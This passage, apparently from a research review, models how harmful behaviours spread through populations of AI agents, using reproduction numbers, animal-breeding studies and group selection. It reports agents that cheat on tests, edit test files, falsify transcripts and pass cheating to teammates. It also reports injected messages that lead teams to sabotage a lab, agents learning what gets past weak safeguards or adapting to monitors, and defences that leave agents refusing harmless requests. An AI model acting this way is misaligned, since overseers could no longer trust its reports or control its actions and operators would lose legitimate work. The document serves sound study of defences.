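Here $\bar{q}\,\bar{d} = 0.225 \times 10.5 \approx 2.36$. The covariance is about −1.66 when the resistant model has the wide reach and +1.66 when the susceptible one does. Adding it to 2.36 gives 0.7 and 4.0 respectively. Multiplying average reach by average susceptibility would incorrectly give 2.36 in both cases.

If some agents also receive more exposures than others, the average must give them more weight. Suppose the agents with the shared folder receive three quarters of all exposures, because they read more as well as write more. $R$ is then 0.85 if those agents run the resistant model and 6.0 if they run the susceptible one.

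The covariance also affects which agents are worth hardening. Suppose retraining cuts the susceptible model's adoption probability from 40% to 5%, a reduction of 87.5%. With $R$ at 4.0, an operator that chose agents at random and reduced each one's susceptibility by that much would have to treat 86% of the population to bring $R$ below 1. An operator that treated only susceptible agents with wide reach would need to treat 43%. Even making the agents that work on private tasks immune would achieve almost nothing.

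The available evidence does not show whether more susceptible agents usually have wider reach. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the two models that adopted the goal most readily were also about twice as likely to write it into new documents, so susceptibility and reach rose together. That comparison covers only four models and one kind of content. Much of the relationship between susceptibility and reach also depends on operators' choices. A company that uses a cheap, weakly protected model to summarise everyone's documents gives wide reach to an agent that may be easy to influence.

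### What animal breeders found

Livestock researchers distinguish an animal's *susceptibility*, its risk of catching a disease from a typical infected animal, from its *infectivity*, its tendency when infected to pass the disease to a typical healthy one. As *A model to estimate effects of SNPs on host susceptibility and infectivity* explains, most genetic studies compare each animal's disease record with its own genes, so they detect only genetic effects on susceptibility. An attack success rate likewise measures only an agent's susceptibility to manipulation, not its tendency to pass the resulting behaviour on.

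In *Indirect Genetic Effects and the Spread of Infectious Disease*, Lipschutz-Powell, Woolliams and colleagues (2012) simulated 100,000 animals in 10,000 groups of ten, started an infection in each group and recorded which animals had caught the disease by a set time. When the animals differed only in infectivity, a conventional statistical model missed nearly all the inherited variation, finding less than 4% of what it found when they differed by the same amount in susceptibility.

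The researchers also tried a model that estimates each animal's effect on its group mates. They then used the results to select the best 10% of animals in four ways, and compared these with making no selection.

| Basis for selection | Mean susceptibility | Mean infectivity | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4.46 |
| Conventional model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.99 |
| New model, effect on the animal itself | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
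| New model, effect on group mates | 0.15 | 0.17 | 2.38 |
| New model, both effects | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.91 |

Selecting on susceptibility alone brought the reproduction number down to 1.99. Surprisingly, including infectivity as well lowered it only slightly further. One reason is that the new model still underestimated differences in infectivity, because it treated every animal as if it were exposing its group mates all the time, although only infected animals can do so.

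*Enhancing genetic disease control by selecting for lower host infectivity and susceptibility* (Tsairidou, Anacleto and colleagues, 2019) found a larger benefit in a later simulation. It followed 20 generations of 10,000 animals, breeding each generation from the better half of the sires. Selecting on either susceptibility or infectivity alone took seven generations to bring the typical reproduction number from 7.64 to below 1, while selecting on both took three. When the inherited differences were smaller and the reproduction number started at 1.99, selecting on both saved only one generation.

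The two studies differ partly in how much selection they applied. Lipschutz-Powell and colleagues kept the same share of animals under every method, so any improvement in infectivity meant somewhat less improvement in susceptibility. Tsairidou and colleagues applied full selection pressure to each trait separately, so their combined scheme had more selection in total. Their main comparison also assumed that breeders could judge infectivity as accurately as susceptibility, though they point out that infectivity is probably harder to measure. Including infectivity still reduced outbreaks when breeders judged it much less accurately.

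Their results also show that transmission often continued below the threshold. After seven generations of selection on susceptibility, the typical reproduction number was below 1, but in half of the groups the first infected animal still infected at least one other.

There is less evidence from real animals. The review *Livestock disease resilience* reports that researchers have shown infectivity to be partly genetic in only a few diseases, mainly because they can rarely measure it directly. *Genetic differences in host infectivity affect disease spread and survival in epidemics* describes one of the few transmission experiments, which used fish from known families.

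Applying these animal studies to AI agents is an analogy, based on the fact that the chance of catching something and the chance of passing it on both enter the reproduction number. Lipschutz-Powell and colleagues suggest that inherited variation in infectivity may persist because natural selection acts more on an animal's own health than on its effect on the herd. If developers train models only to resist attacks, differences in what the models pass on could persist for a similar reason. But unlike a breeder, who has to wait for the next generation, an operator can change an agent's file-write permissions in an afternoon.

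### The cost of suspicious agents

Agents that are hard to influence may also be hard to work with. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured both properties in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent managed the project, another operated the robot, and the other five had jobs such as reviewing literature or analysing data. After the team had started work, the researchers sent a malicious message to one of those five. The attack succeeded if the team sabotaged the laboratory. For that to happen, the message usually had to pass through several agents, often in new wording.

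The researchers compared four defences. Two were instructions in the system prompt. The *passive* one told agents to beware of suspicious requests, and the *active* one also told them to alert their colleagues. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a different malicious request. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned others. The team ran 36 simulations for each defence with each of five OpenAI models.

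In a separate test, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how often the agents complied. The table shows the averages over the five models.

| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

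Unlike the vaccines, the instructions made agents much less cooperative. The difference was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With either instruction, that model avoided sabotage in every run, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and to 17% with the active one. With the passive vaccine, it also avoided sabotage in every run and still accepted 92% of harmless requests. This may be because the vaccines gave agents a remembered example of what an attack looks like, while the instructions gave a general warning that made them suspicious of anything unusual.

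No defence worked equally well on every model. Instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo teams more likely to sabotage the laboratory, and GPT-4o mini teams did so in half the runs with or without the passive vaccine. The differences between the defences in the middle column are also small compared with the margins of error, so the study doesn't establish which prevents sabotage best. It shows more clearly that two defences with similar security can have very different drawbacks.

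All five models are obsolete, the attacks were simple, and accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of teamwork. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they could have measured how well the team did its work. Newer defences could also hinder teamwork. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents to refuse requests to do something and pass it on, but a team leader makes that kind of request when asking agents to adopt a new file format and tell their colleagues.

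Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, call this kind of false alarm "autoimmunity" and propose measuring how often a defence intervenes when nothing is wrong. The defence they propose has six layers, from trusted hardware and isolation to checks on an agent's reasoning, tools and messages to others. Some of their vaccines are rules or prompts. Others adjust the model itself, and they expect these to be harder to talk an agent out of but also harder to build. In the outermost layer, agents share vaccines, so that one made in response to an attack on one agent can protect the rest.

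Such sharing could quickly harden a whole population. It would also create a channel that reaches every agent and that agents have reason to trust. By the covariance argument, whatever sends out the vaccines would have to be among the most robust parts of the system.

### When every copy has the same weakness

The hardening threshold uses an average, which can be misleading when copies of one model share a weakness. Suppose $R$ is 3 for every malicious text, and hardening blocks nine texts in ten completely but leaves the tenth as effective as before. The average $R$ falls to 0.3, but $R$ is still 3 for the tenth text.

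Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse". If all the agents have the same flaw, adding more of them doesn't protect against it, and agents that check one another's work may all approve the same mistake. An operator could easily take their agreement as confirmation that the work is correct.

Using several models can help. Suppose a text works on only one model, contacts are random and each model makes up an equal share of the population. With two models, half of all exposures fall on agents that can't adopt the behaviour, so an $R$ of 3 becomes 1.5. With four models, it becomes 0.75 and the behaviour dies out.

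A mixed population also gives an attacker more targets. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a given text, the chance that at least one of four models is vulnerable is 34%. The operator would see more small failures and fewer that take over the whole population. If the weakest of the four models reaches far more agents than the others, mixing models may not reduce the large failures either.

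Different models also share many weaknesses, even when they come from different developers. Gradient Institute cites a study of over 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and choosing different developers did not remove it. The study measured test errors rather than whether models adopt another agent's behaviour, so it gives no direct estimate of how often the same text would work on two models. But it does make it optimistic to assume that different models' weaknesses are fully independent.

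### Do groups with a shared history resist better?

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that interacting with other agents can protect agents from antisocial behaviour as well as put them at risk. They had ten agents running on Claude 2.1 talk in pairs over 30 rounds. The agents chose their own partners and had no assigned roles or goals.

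Some of these agents then played a game in which two players each received \$100 and decided how much to put into a common pot. The researchers increased the pot by 30% and split it equally. If both players gave everything, each ended up with \$130. But each dollar a player gave returned only 65 cents to that player, so a selfish player would give nothing.

The researchers had one agent play against a free rider that contributed nothing, and then against a second agent. The second agent then played against a third. Agents with no shared history cut their average contribution from \$72.50 to \$34 after meeting the free rider. The agents they played next, which had never met the free rider, cut theirs from \$80 to \$27. In two trios from the group that had talked, contributions fell only from \$100 to about \$80 and \$87 after the free rider, and did not fall at the next step.

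The difference in how far the behaviour spread is real, but the evidence for it comes from very few distinct agents. Both trios came from the same group of ten and shared one agent, so repeating the games 20 times mostly tested the same few histories. The agents without a shared history had held no earlier conversations, so the group's resistance may have come from a context full of friendly talk about cooperation, which an operator could supply without any group. Lai and colleagues noticed that the conversations were relentlessly positive.

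They also warned that a trusted member might do more damage than the outsider in their test, and that a group could fail if harmful agents became central or formed a majority. The later Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to that concern, because the OpenAI agents involved developed a strong sense of belonging that helped sustain the attack. But warnings from honest teammates sharply reduced cheating in some of Vaid's experiments. A shared history may strengthen whatever norms the group already has, which would help only if those norms are good.

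### When competition rewards selfish agents

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) considers a harder case, in which agents start out aligned but competition favours those that stop being aligned. He simulated 100 farms run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, half growing barley and half growing hops. The farms had to trade to make beer, and each then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms died, and the farms that had invested most received new farms that ran on copies of their rules.

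All the farms in a run began with the same short constitution, which included a rule to give humans at least half the beer. After each round, the agents revised their rules to record what they had learned, and each farm had a 25% chance of having one rule rewritten from scratch. Farms could read a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each.

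| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't give | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that are not equally selective | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when giving is rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Farms that only promised to give soon lost out to more selfish ones. Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline. But the strictest rules also blocked many productive trades, so humans received hardly more beer than under simpler rules.

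A simple calculation explains why strict enforcement can suddenly fail. Let a share $u$ of farms be selfish, and suppose the others give away half their beer and trade only with one another. Selfish farms can then trade only among themselves, so each has a chance $u$ of meeting a willing partner and invests everything it makes. An enforcing farm has a chance $1-u$ and invests half. The selfish farms grow faster when

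$$u > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u), \quad\text{or}\quad u > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Enforcement therefore repels a few selfish farms but collapses once they make up more than a third of the population. For this reason, Chassang proposed the flexible constitution, under which farms give less and trade more freely when generous partners are scarce, so they survive to enforce the rules later. It worked best of the four, but giving still declined over time. With the other three constitutions, humans received only about 6% of the beer by the last 20 rounds.

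Every farm would have passed a test of its rules on the first day, so the simulation clearly shows a population losing a property that all its members once had. But it assumes that agents can rewrite their own rules and that the rewritten versions survive. Preventing this would strengthen individual agents, and the experiment doesn't test how well that would work. Chassang also accepts that the reports on Hugging Face show no agents making full copies of themselves, and sees a closer parallel in how ideas and techniques spread on the message board.

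### What divides the positions

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the best support for the view that the present risk is limited and easy to reduce. In their simulations, harmful ideologies spread less readily than benign ones, a busy social network stopped every chain that relied on persuasion, and a one-paragraph warning in the prompt made agents almost immune. Someone convinced by these results would keep improving individual models and add such a warning.

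Chassang argues that alignment is also a property of the group. He writes that even if developers could guarantee that every agent is aligned at release, such agents might not come to dominate the population. The experiments on conformity also suggest this, but for a different reason. Without any manipulation, groups in those studies settled on outcomes that their members did not favour individually.

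Shen and colleagues call for layers of defence that protect both single agents and the traffic between them. They compare alignment during training to a constitution and defences at run time to law enforcement. Peigné and colleagues also argue for testing whole teams, because an instruction may take several steps to reach the agent that acts on it, and agents may change their behaviour after repeated messages.

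Studies disagree partly because they examine different kinds of spread, so the reassuring and worrying results can both be right. The reassuring results mostly concern texts containing a request to adopt something and pass it on, which a model can learn to recognise. The worrying results mostly concern imitation, conformity or competition, where there may be no suspicious request to refuse.

The positions make different predictions about agents that resist imitation as well as instructions. If individual hardening is enough, teams of such agents should stay safe on realistic work, regardless of which agents read which files. Claude Opus 5.5's clean record is the best evidence for this so far, but it comes from one kind of task. If safety depends substantially on the group, teams with the same average robustness should behave differently depending on whether their weaker agents are the best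 connected. The formula for $R$ predicts such a difference, though its size in a real deployment depends on how much agents vary in susceptibility and reach.

### Cutting contacts and speeding recovery

Hardening is only one way to lower $R$. Lipschutz-Powell and colleagues point out that animals may also differ genetically in how often they meet others and how quickly they recover, and both matter for agents too. In the earlier notation,

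$$R = \frac{\lambda\,q}{\gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ is the exposure rate and $\gamma$ the recovery rate.

If a carrier exposes three agents an hour for ten hours, and each has a 10% chance of adopting the behaviour, $R$ is 3. An operator could bring $R$ below 1 by reducing the adoption probability to under 3.3%, by allowing fewer than one exposure an hour, or by resetting carriers in less than three hours and 20 minutes. Each of these changes alone requires a reduction of more than two-thirds, but reducing all three quantities by 31% would also bring $R$ below 1.

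The measures have different weaknesses. Hardening lowers $q$ for the behaviours it covers but may do nothing for others. Restricting which files each agent can read or write works against both persuasion and imitation, but it removes some of the reason for having a team. Resets leave the team's structure intact, but the operator must first notice the behaviour and must also clean up the files that carriers leave behind.

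Chassang warns that weak safeguards could let agents learn what gets past them and share it, much as low doses of antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw something similar in their long chains, where some of the texts that survived spread better than the originals. Chassang recommends containing a misaligned agent quickly, tracing the files it created or opened, and making them inaccessible to other agents. He also suggests keeping some of the models used for monitoring out of general use, so that agents can't adapt to them.

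Only a limit on reach works regardless of what the agents read. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $d$. In the example above, a text that worked on every copy of the model would raise $R$ from 3 to 30, and $R$ would still be 10 in a team that had cut its contacts by two thirds. To keep $R$ below 1 against any text, the average carrier would have to expose fewer than one other agent before its reset, and few teams could work under that rule.

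## How can AI systems be selected for their effect on the group?

Anyone choosing between AI systems can score each one by what its whole team achieves, or by its own result plus an estimate of how much it helps or harms its teammates. Livestock breeders have used both methods, with a large effect in one experiment on hens. There is much less evidence for language-model agents, and it comes mainly from simple games, in which successful individuals spread and nobody selected whole groups.

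### Where selection acts

Selection happens whenever some variants leave more copies than others. Developers train several versions of a model and release the one that tests best. Users switch to whichever assistant serves them better. Agents copy successful peers, as some did on the message board in the Hugging Face intrusion. Accepted work also shapes what later agents do, as happened in Vaid's teams when cheats were accepted.

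Selection usually depends on an agent's individual results, so an agent that does well at its teammates' expense can spread as easily as one that does well by helping them. In a mild example from Hu and colleagues' study, an agent trained to cheat was given extra coding tasks. Animal breeders have the same problem. In *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals*, Wade, Bijma and colleagues (2010) warn that competition may increase when breeders select animals on their own performance and ignore their effects on other animals.

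Selection can also spread a trait that no developer chose. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) distinguishes the score a developer gives a variant from the number of descendants it leaves. In a population split equally between two variants that can copy and modify themselves, one might lose a safety restriction in 1% of its copies and the other in 10%. If both leave the same number of copies, 5.5% of the next generation lacks the restriction. If the riskier variant leaves three times as many, the figure rises to 7.75%, even though testing each variant would still show rates of 1% and 10%.

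### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published a general formula for such changes in 1970. Let $z$ be any measurable trait, $w$ the number of copies an agent leaves, and $\Delta z$ the difference between an agent and the average of its copies. A bar marks a population average. The average trait then changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\text{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

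The covariance measures selection, and it is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures imperfect copying.

The equation also works for groups, as *The Price Equation Program* explains. Let $z$ be the share of cooperators in a group and $w$ the average number of copies its members leave. The covariance then measures selection *between* groups, and the other term measures selection *within* them.

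Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with eight cooperators and one with two. Everyone benefits from cooperation, so the number of copies each agent leaves is one plus twice the share of cooperators in its group. Cooperators leave 0.2 fewer copies than the other agents in their group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Copies per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
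| Copies per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators' copies out of all copies | 19.2 of 24.4 | 2.4 of 13.6 | 21.6 of 38 |
| Cooperators after | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. The Price equation gives the size of each effect. Members of group A leave 2.44 copies on average and members of group B leave 1.36, for an overall average of 1.9. Selection between groups adds $0.162/1.9$, or 8.5 percentage points, to the cooperators' overall share, and selection within groups subtracts $0.032/1.9$, or 1.7 points, for a net gain of 6.8 points.

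That gain does not last by itself. If the two groups keep growing separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 70% after five generations. It then falls because nearly all agents belong to group A, where the share of cooperators is still shrinking. If the original 20 agents are instead mixed into two identical groups, the share drops at once from 50% to 47.4%, because selection between groups only works when the groups differ.

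*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* makes this point in general terms, and the example allows an exact condition. If cooperation brings a benefit $b$ (here 2) and costs $c$ (here 0.2), cooperators increase when

$$\frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\bar{P}(1-\bar{P})} > \frac{c}{b},$$

where $P$ is the share of cooperators in a group. The left side is 0 if all groups have the same mix and 1 if every group consists entirely of one type. In groups formed at random it is about $1/n$, where $n$ is the group size. Cooperators in this example therefore increase only if random groups have fewer than $b/c = 10$ members. If each group contains copies of a single agent, however, they increase at any group size.

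Biologists long argued over whether such results come from selection between groups or from relatives helping one another. *Price's equation made clear* argues that these are two descriptions of the same process. An AI agent's closest relatives are copies of the same model, and an operator can put as many of them in a team as it likes.

The equation can also describe organisations that employ both people and AI agents. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes a version with separate terms for selection among a firm's human workers and among its AI agents. The framework is theoretical, but it points to a practical problem. A firm could keep its most successful teams while each team rewarded the agents that took credit from their colleagues.

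The between-group term can be positive even when agents do not affect one another, because a team that happens to have more capable members will do better whether or not they interact. An agent's effect on its teammates therefore has to be measured directly.

### Adding up an agent's effects

Animal breeders began to treat such influence as a trait in its own right after the geneticist Bruce Griffing's work in the 1960s. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, explain that Griffing separated an animal's effect on its own performance from its effect on each group mate. The second quantity is its *social effect*. In a group of $n$, a candidate's total value is

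$$T = D + (n-1)\,S,$$

where $D$ is its effect on its own result and $S$ its average effect on each of the other $n-1$ members.

Suppose two candidates are competing for one place in a team of eight agents. The first adds 3 to its own result but lowers each colleague's by 0.5, so its total value is $3 + 7 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$. The second adds only 1 to its own result but raises each colleague's by 0.2, for a total of $1 + 7 \times 0.2 = 2.4$. Testing each candidate alone would select the first, which makes the team worse. The first would be the right choice in a team of three, with a total of 2.0 against 1.4, but the second is better in teams of four or more.

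The formula also shows why selecting whole groups works. Each member's result contains its own effect and the social effects of everyone else. In the sum of these results, each agent's $D$ appears once and its $S$ appears $n-1$ times, so the group's result is the sum of its members' total values plus chance. Keeping the best groups therefore favours agents with a high total value, even if nobody has estimated the social effects.

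Selecting individuals can make the group worse. Griffing showed that if the agents that do best for themselves also tend to harm others, selecting them increases that harm. Selecting whole groups improves the group however an agent's effects on itself and on others are related.

*Multilevel Selection 1* (Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk, 2007) developed the theory further, and *Multilevel Selection 2* (Bijma, Muir and colleagues, 2007) gave a method for estimating the effects from data. In principle, someone testing AI agents would place each candidate in many teams with different colleagues and compare how those colleagues did.

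Some experiments with language models have already measured social effects, though not under that name. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single warning from an honest agent cut the share of teammates that cheated from 64% to 21%. If that effect held for all seven teammates in a team of eight, the honest agent would prevent about three cases of cheating. A test that recorded only the agent's own conduct would not count these, and if it counted only passing code, the agent would score zero.

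The formula assumes that effects add up and that an agent's effect is the same on every colleague, however many there are. But an agent with limited time to help would give each colleague less of it in a larger team. A behaviour that passes along a chain can also affect agents that never had contact with the first carrier. The group's overall result includes that damage, but a simple estimate of $S$ may assign it to the wrong agent, a difficulty breeders also have with infectivity.

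### Muir's hens

Hens in crowded cages may peck one another to death, so a hen's survival depends heavily on her cage mates. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a breeding experiment, begun in 1982, in which William Muir housed each sire's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

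Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Average survival during the year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The hens also laid more often, but most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality was 9.1%, so the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone. But this comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by the sixth generation, when feed or care might also have changed.

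A later comparison by Muir and colleagues covered that gap and added a commercial line from the same original stock. Breeders had selected this line for about 20 more years, based on how productive hens were in single-bird cages. In the comparison, all three lines lived in cages of 12 with untrimmed beaks and full light.

| Line | How breeders selected it | Mortality in cages of 12 |
|---|---|---|
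| Commercial | On individual production in single-bird cages | 89% |
| Control | Not selected | 54% |
| Group-selected | On the results of family groups | 20% |

The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single-bird cages but did worst when housed with other hens, where the ranking for egg production reversed. Egg farms normally trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. The experiment did neither, so it showed the problem in full. Even so, two decades of improvement on an individual test had apparently made the hens considerably worse at living together. An AI developer that tunes its models only on solo benchmarks could not detect a similar decline.

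Muir selected families, which probably mattered. In another experiment that Muir and colleagues describe, breeders selected quail for body weight in cages of 16. The only difference in procedure was that some birds shared a cage with relatives and others with birds chosen at random. Weight rose about ten times as fast in the birds caged with relatives, and the increase in the random cages was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A bird that bullies its relatives reduces the weight gain of birds that share many of its genes, so the bullying harms its own line more than bullying unrelated birds would.

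The researchers also tried estimating each quail's effect on itself and on its cagemates, then selecting on the total. This worked better than ordinary selection but fell short of the theoretical gain, most likely because of errors in the estimates. Rejecting a whole cage is cruder but requires no such estimates.

### When language-model strategies compete

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) applied selection at two levels to learning programs before large language models became common. The agents played games in which greed ruined a shared resource. One part of each agent learned how to act, and another determined what it found rewarding. The researchers selected the first part on the agent's own score. The agents cooperated much better when the second part was selected on the whole group's score than when it was also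 selected on the agent's own score.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to groups of language model agents. Twelve agents played a donation game in pairs. The higher-scoring half survived each generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment showed that the same selection rule can produce different group behaviour depending on the model.

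Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with either *collective* instructions (such as "altruistic" or "prosocial") or *selfish* ones (such as "opportunistic"). Each model then turned its strategies into 512 short programs for each combination of game and instruction.

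In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pot that doubles in value and is shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. In the resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Every game lasted 20 rounds, and players knew only how many others had cooperated, not which ones.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an instruction. After several games in random groups, each user compared results with another user and was more likely to copy that user's choice if it had earned more. A few users switched at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%,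 the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish instructions dominated every game in groups of 64. In groups of four, collective instructions persisted in the public goods and resource games, but they held a majority only in the resource game. Gemini also contributed a lot to the high welfare in that game, because 84% of users used its strategies, and even the selfish ones left enough of the resource to regrow in groups of four.

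In the large public goods groups, where users copied successful individuals, selfish GPT strategies spread to 65% of users, although groups made up mostly of them earned close to the lowest possible total. Selfish Gemini strategies did well in groups of their own but reached only 16%. Anyone who chose between the two by testing whole groups of copies would have preferred Gemini.

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protected cooperation in the small groups, because some of them happened to contain only collective agents. This can be only part of the explanation. In one round of the public goods game, cooperating costs 1 and the benefit is 2, so by the condition derived earlier, unconditional cooperators would win only if random groups had fewer than two members. But most of these strategies respond to what others did in earlier rounds. In a group of four, an agent gets back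 half of what it contributes, and its choice can visibly change what the others do next. In a group of 64, it gets back about 3% and has little influence.

The general result held when each user played four times as many games per generation, and when the researchers made users more or less responsive to differences in earnings. But these are small models, and the strategies could only cooperate or defect, without communicating. The simulation also assumes that people choose assistants by copying whoever earns more. It shows the effect of that pressure, but real users have other reasons for their choices.

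In both this experiment and Vallinder and Hughes', individuals succeeded or failed on their own scores, so neither selected whole groups as Muir's did. An experimenter could repeat Muir's design with AI by running many teams of agents and replacing the worst teams with copies of the best.

### Scoring an agent by its absence

A *difference reward* gives an agent credit for what the group achieves with it minus what the group achieves without it:

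$$R_i = G(\text{whole group}) - G(\text{group without agent } i).$$

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea at NASA around 2000 for groups of learning programs. Researchers have since tested it on problems such as coordinating simulated rovers and managing air traffic.

An agent's difference reward is the team's result with that agent minus the result without it. If eight agents complete 40 tasks and seven of them would have completed 41 without the eighth, the eighth agent's difference reward is −1, even if it completed five tasks itself. It might have left broken code that stopped its colleagues from completing six others. When effects add up, the difference reward equals the breeders' total value. For example, if a candidate in a team of eight adds 3 to its own result and takes 0.5 from each of its seven teammates, removing it would raise the team's result by 0.5.

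Difference rewards are useful in training because an agent can raise its reward only by raising the group's result by the same amount. This is because the reward subtracts the result the group would have had without the agent, which the agent's behaviour can't change. Rewarding an agent only for its own output doesn't guarantee this. Giving every agent the full group result as its reward would also create the right incentive, but each agent's reward would then depend on everything the other agents did, making it hard to learn from.

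Difference rewards can badly undervalue backups. If two reviewers both catch the same dangerous error, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a reward of zero. An operator that dismissed both because of these scores would let the error through. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every possible smaller team. With eight agents, it requires testing up to 256 teams, compared with nine for difference rewards.

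Neither Vaid nor Willis and colleagues scored agents this way, although both could have rerun their groups with one agent removed. For a safety test, $G$ could count the whole team's violations instead of completed tasks. If an agent started a chain of cheating, its score would then count every violation in the chain that would not have happened without that agent.

### Cost, noise and mixing

All these methods need much more computation in large teams. Suppose two candidates differ by 2 points in what they add to the team's result, and each member's result varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. To make the difference twice its standard error, a tester needs about 400 runs per candidate in teams of eight and 3,200 in teams of 64. Each run in the larger team also involves eight times as many agents, so the test takes 64 times as much computation.

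Filling the whole team with copies of the candidate makes the signal much stronger. In a team of eight, the 2-point difference becomes 16 points, and about seven runs per candidate are enough if the copies' errors are independent. If the copies always fail together, the tester needs about 50 runs. Testing copies together is an extreme version of caging related quail together, and it is much easier to do with software.

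But testing a model in a team of its own copies only shows how it affects those copies. It might cooperate well with them and still mislead every other model it works with. Testers therefore also need mixed teams, which cost more to run.

Selecting groups also works poorly if agents copy freely across group boundaries. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) modelled this for people who use AI in creative work. Some let AI produce most of the work, and others used it only for suggestions. Heavy use immediately improved individual results but reduced the variety a group needs to make new discoveries.

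In a freely mixing population of 1,000, heavy use took over. When the researchers divided the population into three groups, light use won in one simulation where 85% of encounters were within a group. Across a broader set of simulations with other settings, light use spread only when that share was above about 90%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little empirical support so far, and it concerns people, not agents. But it suggests that even modest contact between groups can cancel the advantage of a habit whose benefits come slowly.

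Agent teams are often poorly separated, sometimes without their operator's knowledge. Stronger boundaries would keep the teams different enough to select between, and would also reduce how many agents each carrier of a behaviour can reach.

However, replacing weak teams with copies of a strong one gives hidden behaviours another way to spread. If the winning agents have a hidden behaviour in their memory files, the operator copies that too. The behaviour then reaches the whole population in a few rounds of selection, even if it could never have spread between teams by persuasion. Copying only the model and its instructions, and starting each new team with clean memory files, removes much of this risk, but it doesn't help if the behaviour is in the instructions or the weights. Repeated selection also leaves fewer distinct agents, which makes them more likely to all share a weakness.

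### When the best-scoring group is the problem

Groups can raise their scores at the expense of people outside them. In Huang and colleagues' pricing experiment, sellers that kept prices high would earn more together than sellers that competed, so an operator that kept the most profitable groups would be selecting for cartels. Counting the buyers as part of the group removes this reward, because the buyers lose every extra dollar the sellers earn.

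The same problem would arise in Vaid's coding teams if someone selected them by how much code passed the tests. No honest solution could pass, so the highest-scoring team would be the one in which cheating spread fastest. Difference rewards would not help, because they are calculated from the same group score, and an agent that taught all its colleagues to cheat would receive a very large reward.

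*Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* points out that group selection ties each member's success to the group's, which encourages cooperation. This shared fate can also discourage an agent from reporting a colleague if the report would lower the team's score. A score that rewards honest reports, or at least doesn't penalise a team for making them, would weaken the incentive to stay silent.

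Muir selected hens for egg production and survival, which the hens could not falsify. AI agents can edit test files and falsify transcripts, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. A group score is safe to select on only if it comes from checks and records that no member of the group can change.

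## How can spread be tested before deployment?

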